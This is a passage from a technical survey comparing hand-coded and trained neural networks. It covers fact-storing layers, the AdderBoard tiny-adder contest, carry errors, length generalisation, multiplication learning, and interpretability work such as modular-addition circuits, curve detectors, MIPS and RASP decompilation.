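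Both constructions grow at the same rate as trained layers but are larger. Dugan and colleagues' construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than a 2024 construction, but about 20 times more than trained layers. When they kept the two-part design but trained both parts, the difference shrank to about a factor of four, so most of the extra weights came from using calculated and random weights rather than from the design. Garcia and colleagues' best construction fits each weight matrix to the facts by least squares and needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained layer. Inside a transformer, the constructed layer needed at most three times as many.

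Gradient descent does better on this task than any known construction, whereas it usually fails to find the smallest network for the Game of Life. One difference is that the training data here contain every fact, so the network does not have to learn a rule that generalizes to unseen cases. A great many settings of the weights also store the same facts, and training only has to find one of them.

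A layer that stores facts correctly on its own may still fail inside a transformer, because the attention layer before it passes on a slightly distorted key. The distortion grows with the amount of irrelevant text, so the correct value has to score well above the others. Dugan and colleagues found that layers that held more facts were harder for a transformer to use.

Because the facts sit in one layer, replacing that layer can replace the facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on made-up sentences about books and their authors, using a fixed layer to store who wrote what. They then changed 10% of the facts by swapping in a new layer, without retraining anything else. The score reflected whether the changed facts were right, the other facts stayed the same and rephrased questions gave the new answers. With a trained replacement layer, the model scored 0.999 out of 1,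 compared with 0.550 for the best existing method for editing facts. With a constructed layer, it scored more than 0.98, compared with 0.847 for the existing method. They have not yet tried this on a full-size language model, where many layers may store a fact together.

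## Addition and multiplication: hand-coded and trained transformers

Sah's arithmetic circuits use more than a million weights, but a transformer built only to add two ten-digit numbers needs very few. In 2026 a public contest called AdderBoard collected the smallest such transformers and ranked hand-coded and trained ones separately, so addition is one of the best tasks for comparing the two kinds.

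### The AdderBoard contest

The contest grew out of an experiment by the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. He asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code returned one with 6,080 parameters (weights), and Codex returned one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone.

An entry must contain self-attention and write the sum one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input. The code that runs the model must be ordinary text-generation code with no steps specific to addition. The test consists of 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, such as sums with very long carries.

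By April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry on the leaderboard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had reported a trained adder with 57 parameters in March, but the leaderboard did not yet list it. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-coded adder with 5 parameters, which an AI agent had designed in eight minutes. The previous record was 6 by a disputed count and 10 by a strict one.

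### Adding without carrying

One hand-coded entry, with 36 parameters, never computes a carry. Its author explains the design in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The network reads both numbers in the usual order, padded with zeros to ten digits, and writes an eleven-digit answer:

1. An attention head gives each digit its place value. It attends to the markers in the text (the start, the plus sign and the equals sign), and its attention weight falls tenfold with each position after a marker. The digits of a number therefore get values in the ratio 10⁹ to 10⁸ to 10⁷ and so on. Digits after the equals sign get negative values.
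2. A feed-forward layer multiplies each digit by its place value.
3. A second attention layer averages these products over all N positions. Multiplied by N, the average is R, the sum of the two numbers minus the part of the answer already written.
4. For each digit d from 0 to 9, the network compares R with (d + ½) times the current place value. It writes the digit with the smallest difference.

Attention can't multiply by N, so the network divides the ten candidates by N instead.

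The first step needs attention weights that shrink with distance. Ordinary attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends to a single marker would give it the full weight at any distance. This network adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so a marker with score x gets a weight of about eˣ when x is very negative. At distance k the score is −30 − k·ln 10, so the weight is about e⁻³⁰ × 10⁻ᵏ.

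In 9,999,999,999 + 8, the carry runs through every column. At the start, R = 10,000,000,007. The first digit of the answer has a place value of 10¹⁰, and in those units R is 1.0000000007. This is slightly closer to 1.5 than to 0.5, so the network writes 1, which leaves R = 7. For each of the next nine digits, the nearest candidate is 0.5, so the network writes 0. At the last digit, 7 is exactly halfway between 6.5 and 7.5, and the network has to resolve the tie in favour of the larger digit to get the correct answer, 10,000,000,007.

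A long carry takes no extra steps, but it requires very precise numbers. The 32-bit format would round R to 10,000,000,000 and lose the 7, so the network uses 64-bit numbers (double precision). According to the leaderboard, one other hand-coded entry, with 33 parameters, also uses double precision. The 36-parameter network's designer doubts that training could find this design, because its very large outputs would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision.

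### Reading the carry from the answer

Ganesan's 5-parameter network adds from the units digit upwards, carrying as it goes. Its input is the ten digits of the first number, a 0, the ten digits of the second number and another 0, followed by the answer so far. Digits in the same column are 11 positions apart and the position code repeats every 11 positions, so an attention head can pick out a whole column at once.

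To write a digit, the network combines three results:

- One head averages the two digits in the current column, and a factor of 2 turns the average into their sum.
- The other head looks at the previous column and computes s − o, where s is the sum of its two digits and o is the answer digit written there. If that column produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if it also received one. Otherwise it is 0 or −1. A sigmoid gate with a threshold of 4.5 turns this into a carry of 1 or 0.
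- The output stage arranges the ten digits in a circle, 36° apart. It turns by 36° for each unit of the column's sum plus the carry, and writes the digit it reaches. A total of 10 is a full turn, which gives 0.

For 9,999,999,999 + 1, the steps are:

| Column | Digits | s − o in previous column | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 + 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
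| Each of the next eight | 9 + 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Last | 0 + 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 1 |

The five parameters are the 36° angle, the factor of 2, the gate's threshold, and two numbers that make the attention and gate sharp. The network passed all 10,010 tests with each of three sets of random sums. The reasoning about s − o also covers every other pair of ten-digit numbers if the attention and gate are sharp enough, because each column's carry follows from the column before it.

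### What the parameter counts leave out

AdderBoard counts a reused weight only once and doesn't count fixed position codes, so it leaves out the number 11, which lines up the columns in Ganesan's network. In the 36-parameter network, attention falls at a rate of ln 10, which supplies all the place values. The network's author admits that this rate arguably ought to count.

The same author counts 95 nonzero parameters in the full weight matrices, but 36 without those that only copy a value. The code in *TinyAdder* also includes a 9-parameter version, which uses a built-in function to generate number sequences and is described there as pushing the rules.

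In the session after the 5-parameter design, Ganesan's agents reported an adder with one parameter. They had moved the other four into the program as constants, and warned that a reviewer might see these as hidden weights. The network still needed the same five numbers, and under a stricter count, the total was again 5. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a separate contest that counts frozen parameters and most stored constants as well as trainable weights.

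These choices affect any comparison with trained networks. Zarechnev calculates that training needs 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding, based on a hand-coded adder with 40. The ratio rises to 5.7 if the baseline is the 10-parameter entry on the April leaderboard. A parameter count also doesn't measure how much information each parameter holds or how much of the solution is built into the architecture. The description lengths used for the counting networks would be a fairer measure, but the contest doesn't compute them.

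### How small adders learn

Zarechnev started from another contestant's 242-parameter design and reduced it in twelve steps, training each version from random weights. The final network has one layer and one attention head. Several choices made it possible:

- **Number format.** The numbers and the answer start with the units digit, so everything that determines a carry comes before the digit it affects.
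- **Structured digits.** An ordinary table of digit codes would need 20 parameters here. Zarechnev placed the ten digits at equal steps along an arc of a circle, which takes three: the radius, the starting angle and the step.
- **Low-rank weights.** A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 weights. Writing it as a column of five numbers times a row of five leaves 10.
- **Shared weights.** One 2 × 5 matrix does three jobs in different parts of the network.

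Some of these restrictions failed in larger versions and worked in smaller ones. Restricting the attention output to low rank gave 0.08% accuracy in a 170-parameter network but 100% in the 74-parameter one. Zarechnev therefore had to retest every restriction at each size.

The choice of training examples mattered most. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so in random sums long carries are exponentially rare. Zarechnev (evindor in the contest) made 80% of the early training examples carry-heavy and reduced this share steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier schedule had started at 30% and removed these examples once accuracy was high. With a larger share, removing them at that point made training oscillate, because accuracy fell as soon as they were gone.

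About one run in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with the old schedule, while all three runs at 74 parameters succeeded with the new one. If the true success rate were still 10%, all three runs would succeed only once in a thousand attempts, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But three runs don't prove that training always succeeds, and Zarechnev lists a single successful seed for the 57-parameter network. That run took about five minutes, and the network learned to add quite suddenly, around step 44,000 of 60,000.

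### Carries that random tests miss

About 0.3% of random ten-digit sums contain a carry that passes through three or more columns. A network that got all of these sums wrong could still score 99.7% and qualify for AdderBoard.

Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found this kind of gap in a trained one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. The model writes the highest digit first, so it has to predict each carry before writing the digits below it. For a middle digit, it adds the two digits in that column, then adds 1 if the next column to the right produces a carry, or if that column adds up to 9 and the column to its right produces a carry.

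This rule looks only two columns ahead. It works for 45 + 55 but fails for 445 + 555, where a carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. The thousands digit comes out as 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez predicted the failure from the network's algorithm and confirmed it in tests. The network's average loss was low, so a random test would have been unlikely to reveal the problem.

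Most of the best trained entries in AdderBoard pass all the edge cases and the random sums, so they don't have such an obvious gap. Others make occasional errors, and the lowest-scoring one on the April leaderboard gets 99.03%. The listed hand-coded entries score 100%, except for one that scores about 100% and had not yet gone through the full test. Even a perfect score can't rule out rare errors, since only about one random sum in 44,000 has a carry that passes through five or more columns. For a hand-coded network, an argument like the one about s − o can cover these cases.

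Hand-coding a network doesn't make it work on longer numbers. Arch222's *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder* reports no errors on 100,000 sums but deliberately leaves numbers of more than ten digits unsupported. Ganesan's network relies on columns being 11 positions apart, so eleven-digit numbers would require a different position code. Trained entries have the same problem. A 311-parameter one gave 96913456789 as the answer to 12345678900 + 1.

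A recurrent network would avoid this problem because it can read one column at a time and remember only the carry. Liu estimates in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that such a network would need fewer than 10 parameters.

### Longer numbers than in training

Transformers trained on short inputs generalise to longer ones on some tasks but not others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough. RASP-L restricts arithmetic on positions, so a program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't compute "the position n + 1 places back".

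Addition in the usual format needs this kind of arithmetic because the distance between matching digits depends on the length n of the numbers. Zhou and colleagues added markers, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5 b4 + a3 b7 and a program can find a digit's partner by its marker. They also had the network write the answer starting with the units digit, which shortens the program for carries. With these changes, transformers could add numbers longer than those they were trained on.

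The conjecture doesn't define "short" exactly and has no proof. Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a rigorous version in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replace gradient descent with an idealised learner. This learner chooses, from all the transformers that fit the training inputs, one that minimises a penalty on large weights and on complicated use of positions. They prove that the learner generalises to longer inputs for a certain class of functions, once the training inputs are long enough.

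For functions in this class, the amount of information that must pass from the first half of the input to the second can grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Adding two n-digit numbers in the usual format exceeds this limit, because the second half has to receive all n digits of the first number. The theory therefore gives a reason for the failures on plain addition. However, it concerns an idealised learner and doesn't establish how long the training inputs need to be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) later derived bounds on that length in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*.

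Other researchers have changed the position codes instead of adding markers. If digits with the same place value share a position code and the network writes out intermediate steps, trained transformers can add numbers two to three times longer than those in training. They can also add two to three times as many numbers at once as in training.

Large language models have the same difficulties with long numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer, with 100 sums at each length. Every model became much less accurate on long numbers, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still made mistakes when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the result.

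Two kinds of error account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's:

- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted. For Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o the most common shift was three digits, probably because models often read numbers in chunks of several digits.
- **Close carries.** The model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

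Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors occur largely independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 columns that add up to 9 or 10, counting the incoming carry, so a 2% error rate per column would make about a third of the answers wrong. In Ganesan's hand-coded network, by contrast, 9 and 10 are both far above the threshold of 4.5.

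### Why multiplication is harder to learn

In a sum, each column involves two digits and a carry. In a product, a single column can involve every digit of both numbers. Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of two four-digit numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits and so on. Column k collects all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k and then adds the carry from column k − 1. For 1234 × 5678, the columns are:

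| Column | Sum of products | With carry | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| 1 | 28 + 24 = 52 | 55 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 + 21 + 16 = 61 | 66 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 + 18 + 14 + 8 = 60 | 66 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 + 12 + 7 = 34 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, are 7,006,652. Column 3 alone uses all eight digits of the two numbers, plus a carry that depends on the earlier columns.

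*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025) examines why transformers fail to learn four-digit multiplication from questions and answers alone. Even a 12-layer network failed under this standard training. For comparison, the paper analyses a transformer that learned the task through implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them until the network has to do the work internally. In the version that *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes, padding symbols replace the steps.

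The successful network learned to combine digits from all the positions needed to compute each column. The network trained in the ordinary way settled into a local minimum that lacked these long-range connections.

Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a second loss that required a linear readout of the network's internal values to predict the running sum for each column (the "With carry" number in the table). With this loss, a two-layer transformer got 99% of four-digit products right. The architecture could therefore represent the task almost perfectly, and ordinary training failed because of optimisation error.

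The running sums play the same role as the slopes and XOR outputs that made parity learnable, and supplying them requires knowing long multiplication. Unlike the results on parity, the multiplication result is experimental, and no theorem rules out success with more data or better settings.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the emphasis on long-range connections, arguing that they arise only because transformers read numbers as a single line of symbols. If the products aᵢbⱼ are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a local rule with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly, can carry out the multiplication. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' result, which is for transformers that read a line of text. But choosing this grid required knowing long multiplication,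 so the layout already supplies part of the solution.

### Products with and without written steps

Current language models can multiply short numbers without writing any steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right this way, but even the best cannot do five-digit products. On four-digit products, which are of intermediate difficulty, Claude Opus 4.5 does better when the text contains meaningless filler tokens, which suggests that it can use the extra positions to compute.

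*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that the memory needed for multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits if the model doesn't write out intermediate steps. Writing them out keeps the memory roughly constant, because the model then needs only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition.

But the steps have to be small enough for the network. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer transformer with about 10.6 million parameters that added two numbers almost perfectly but got none of the multi-digit products right. For 983 × 43, it correctly split the problem into six simpler products, starting with 900 × 40 = 36,000. It then had to add all six in one step and answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The prescribed format had no running total, which would have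 turned the last step into a series of the two-number additions the network could already do.

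## Learned circuits that people have read and rebuilt by hand

Ordinary training fails to find the long multiplication algorithm, but on some other tasks it finds a solution that a person can also write down. The best-studied example is addition modulo a prime number P, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With P = 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 2 because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

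### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until about step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

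Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network places the numbers 0 to P − 1 at equal steps around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with 72° per step, the calculation is:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. The number 3 is at 216°, which gives (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, which gives (0.309, −0.951).
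2. Combine them with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809 and −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle of the number 2.
3. Give each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The scores for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so 2 wins.

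The embedding table does the first step, the attention and feed-forward layers do the second, and the output weights do the third.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles. Consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart, depending on the circle, and each step is 1/113 of a turn. These step counts are called frequencies. An answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

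Nanda and colleagues tested this reading by changing the network and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Replacing the network's outputs with the idealised algorithm's weighted sum of five cosines cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value.

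These tests also showed that gradual changes in the network led up to the sudden jump in accuracy. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 steps and formed the rotation algorithm between steps 1,400 and 9,400. It discarded the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm, only after that. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that continually shrinks the weights, drove this change because the rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. On the counting task, by contrast, penalties on weight size favoured the inexact network over the perfect one.

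### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that add modulo p. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. For input numbers n and m, a hidden unit with frequency k computes

(cos(θn + φ₁) + cos(θm + φ₂))², where θ = 2πk/p,

and its output weight for the answer q is cos(θq + φ₃). The angles φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, called phases, shift the waves.

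Squaring the sum produces the product of the two cosines, and that product contains the term cos(θ(n + m) + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying by the output weight gives a term proportional to

cos(θ(n + m − q) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

Gromov chooses the phases φ₁ and φ₂ at random and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. For the right answer, this term then has its maximum value in every unit. The other terms keep random phases and mostly cancel when the output layer adds up the units. They cancel more completely as the network gets wider, so accuracy rises with width.

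Gromov compared the formula with networks trained by plain gradient descent and by AdamW. The trained weights were also periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was close to zero in most units, especially with AdamW. At a given width, the trained networks were more accurate than the formula because training adjusted the phases so that they cancelled better than random phases do. These networks grokked without regularisation, whereas those of Nanda and colleagues needed it.

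A theorem by Morwani and colleagues helps explain why training finds these weights. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it for networks with at least 4(P − 1) squaring units, or 448 for P = 113. The theorem concerns the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the next-highest score. If such a network has the largest possible margin relative to the size of its weights, then each unit must use a single frequency, its phases must satisfy Gromov's condition, and the network must use every frequency. Training often favours large margins, a preference that led to fragile networks on the classification data of Vardi and colleagues but leads to the rotation algorithm here. However, the theorem assumes that the margin is measured over all possible sums, including those outside the training set, and it does not prove that gradient descent reaches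 the maximum.

The formula covers any function of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p, such as n² + m². *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned similar weights. Networks seem unable to learn other functions, such as n³ + nm² + m. Transformers and simpler networks both failed to learn this one, even when trained on more than 90% of all the cases. A network can represent the function as a table of answers, but the table doesn't help it work out the missing entries.

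Gromov's networks learned modular multiplication too, but Gromov had no formula for it. Doshi and colleagues derived one in 2024, which uses the fact that multiplication turns into addition when numbers are written as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. An earlier analysis of trained networks had found them using all the ordinary frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed a trained transformer using the frequencies of the exponents instead and recovered a version of the rotation algorithm that the ordinary frequencies had not revealed.

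### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues named the rotation algorithm the "Clock" and found that some trained networks use a different one, the "Pizza". A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 from the centre, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs have the same sum on the clock, because 1 + 3 = 4 and 7 + 9 = 16, which is 4 o'clock. The network therefore only needs to determine which line through the centre the midpoint is on. These lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The method fails for 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the centre. A Pizza network needs several frequencies partly because two numbers that are opposite on one frequency's circle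 are usually not opposite on another's.

Small changes to the training settings or the initialisation determined which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used both at once. The reading by Nanda and colleagues was therefore incomplete as an account of how networks learn this task, though their tests still support it for the network they examined. A 2025 paper cited in *The Discrete-Log Clock* places all the known algorithms in one framework, in which each frequency approximately narrows down the answer, much as a number's remainders after division by several different numbers can identify it.

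A convincing account of a network's algorithm can need revision, even when the network is tiny. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) presents the rotation algorithm as a special case of a general method for group operations, such as combining rearrangements of a list. A 2024 analysis of networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects instead found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up the group.

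### Curve detectors in an image classifier

Part of a trained image classifier can also be simple enough to rebuild. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that a team at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. The neurons they understood included a family of ten that respond to curves, each at a different orientation.

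*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explained how the network builds these detectors. The first layers detect edges at particular angles, and later layers combine edges into lines and lines into curves. At each point along its curve, a detector has positive weights from the line detectors that match the curve's direction there. The ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed into them, so someone who understands one detector understands most of the circuit.

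Olah tested this explanation by writing a short Python program to set the weights of a blank network. The program followed the explanation, without copying the trained weights, to set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons in five layers. Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks artificial images of curves. The handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. They handled varied colours and textures less well, so they reproduced the trained detectors' response to clean curves but not all of their behaviour on photographs.

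*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes the match as evidence that the explanation accurately describes the trained circuit. Later work found the explanation incomplete, because the original ten neurons leave gaps between the orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) filled many of these gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activity with a few patterns from a long list. The missing detectors were patterns spread over several neurons, so examining neurons one at a time had not revealed them.

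*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) goes further and describes all the orientations with one block of several dimensions, where the network encodes orientation in waves of several frequencies, much as the modular-addition network encodes numbers. The handmade network copied most of the detectors' response to curves without either discovery, so a good match on test images did not guarantee a complete explanation.

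### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Researchers first wrote down weights for in-context linear regression, then looked for them in trained transformers. The input contains several examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an unknown linear function, followed by a new x. The transformer must predict the matching y without changing its weights.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues constructed an attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent on these examples. The layer is linear, meaning that it uses the match scores directly instead of converting them into proportions. Keys and queries read the x part of each token, and values read the y part. With N examples and step size η, the layer computes

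(η/N) × (y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)).

This is exactly the prediction of a linear model that started with all its weights at zero and took one step of gradient descent on the squared error.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the new x is 4 and η = 0.2. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6. Gradient descent on y = wx moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which also predicts 6. The layer then subtracts this model's predictions from the examples' y values, leaving errors of 1.5 and 3. A second copy of the layer applies the same rule to these errors and adds 3 to the prediction, giving 9. Further layers bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 12.

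Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on many such problems, and its predictions were almost identical to those of the constructed layer. Weights partway between those of the two layers worked about as well. Trained networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to make it converge faster.

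These results don't show that language models learn from examples in the same way. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi point out that the networks in such experiments were trained specifically for in-context regression, whereas language models acquire the ability while learning to predict text. They also argue that the constructed weights have properties that real language models lack. In tests with LLaMA-7B, putting examples in the prompt changed the outputs differently from training on the same examples, and the order of the examples affected the two methods differently. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

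### Turning recurrent networks into Python

Reading a network by hand takes a lot of work, so several groups have tried to automate it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, a system that trains a recurrent network on a task and converts it into a Python program. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test case right, training each size from five random starts.
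2. Simplify the weights. Many different weights give the same behaviour, so a network's weights usually look random. MIPS rewrites them in a standard form and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Turn the network's states into bits or whole numbers. If a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
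4. Search for the shortest formulas that describe how these numbers change at each step, and put them into a program with a loop.

The second step, simplifying the network, can greatly change the resulting program. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, the program from the unsimplified network contained constants such as 198 and 483. The program from the simplified network stored the last five numbers and added them.

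Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks with lists of 10 or 20 numbers. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo as lists of inputs and outputs, with three attempts at each:

| | GPT-4 Turbo succeeded | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS succeeded | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

MIPS's success rate of 32 out of 62 covers only tasks that the recurrent networks could learn perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues removed the others. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date, so we can infer little about current language models from the comparison.

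MIPS's successes included computing the parity of all the bits so far, which gradient descent can learn because the training data give the answer after every bit. It narrowly failed on some tasks, such as finding the difference between the absolute values of two numbers, where a person could recognise the right formula in the extracted table but a few wrong entries prevented MIPS from finding it. Other networks, such as those that found the most frequent number, stored information in continuous quantities that MIPS could not convert into whole numbers.

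### Readable transformers

A transformer can be easier to read if training only allows weights that translate into code. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method by Friedman and colleagues that restricts a transformer to weights corresponding to a valid RASP program. Each variable takes values from a fixed list, and each attention head attends to a single position. The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* (2026) has a similar restriction built into its architecture. Its states are discrete from the start, whereas MIPS has to convert continuous states into discrete ones afterwards.

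In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers trained without such restrictions. Their method reverses what Tracr does. They prove that any GPT-2-style transformer can be translated exactly into a version of RASP if its layer normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation. The translation tracks every path that information can take through the layers, so its size grows exponentially with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, like the smallest GPT-2, would need about 50 trillion variables.

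Huang and colleagues remove every part of the program that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "attend to the same token". They accept the shortened program if it makes the same prediction as the transformer at every tested position for at least 90% of inputs.

The method often produced short programs for transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training. One program found the majority symbol by comparing how often each symbol appeared. Another copied a string by finding the current token earlier in the input and writing the token that followed it. The method did not find programs for transformers that failed on longer inputs. This supports Zhou and colleagues' conjecture that length generalisation depends on short RASP programs, but the failed models may instead have simple algorithms that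 can't be written in this version of RASP.

### Training with few connections

Weight-sparse training makes a network easier to read by removing most of its connections. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many of the remaining parts as they could without making the model less accurate at the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

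One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. An early feed-forward layer uses one unit to detect any quotation mark and another to distinguish the two types. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the model predicts the closing mark. Unlike the program for modular addition, this circuit comes from a model trained to predict real code.

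Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues studied simple tasks, and the circuits for many of the model's other abilities may be much harder to follow.

### Train first, then verify

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, who also worked on MIPS, and Steve Omohundro proposed using such methods for AI safety. Developers would first train a network to do a task. Automated tools would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. The system would run the verified code instead of the network.

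Michaud and colleagues completed these steps for binary addition. The program that MIPS extracted uses the standard ripple-carry method. It keeps a carry bit, outputs the exclusive or of this bit and the two input bits, and sets the next carry to 1 if at least two of the three are 1. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, although they had to prepare the proof by hand. Papazov and colleagues used similar steps in the proofs for their trained adders.

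An extracted program can be useful without matching the network perfectly, because if the proof succeeds, the program is correct even where the network makes mistakes. But a proof needs an exact specification, which exists for addition and not for recognising dogs. When both the specification and the algorithm are simple, a person or a language model can write the program directly. The proposal is most useful when training discovers an algorithm that nobody knows, but the addition algorithm that MIPS found was already known. MIPS succeeded on about half of a set of small tasks, which shows that the approach can work, but it is not yet clear whether it can extract anything useful from a large model.

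### What a rebuilt circuit proves

A successful rebuild proves that the described algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour in the tests, but not that the trained network uses it. Clock and Pizza networks can both add perfectly, so a network's answers alone are not enough to tell which method it uses. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that many different circuits can implement even a single algorithm.

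Changing the trained network itself gives better evidence than building a separate network by hand. Nanda and colleagues replaced the trained network's hidden units with their formulas and checked that it still worked. Their task was also small enough to test every possible input, whereas a set of artificial images could cover only a small part of what the curve detectors might respond to in photographs.

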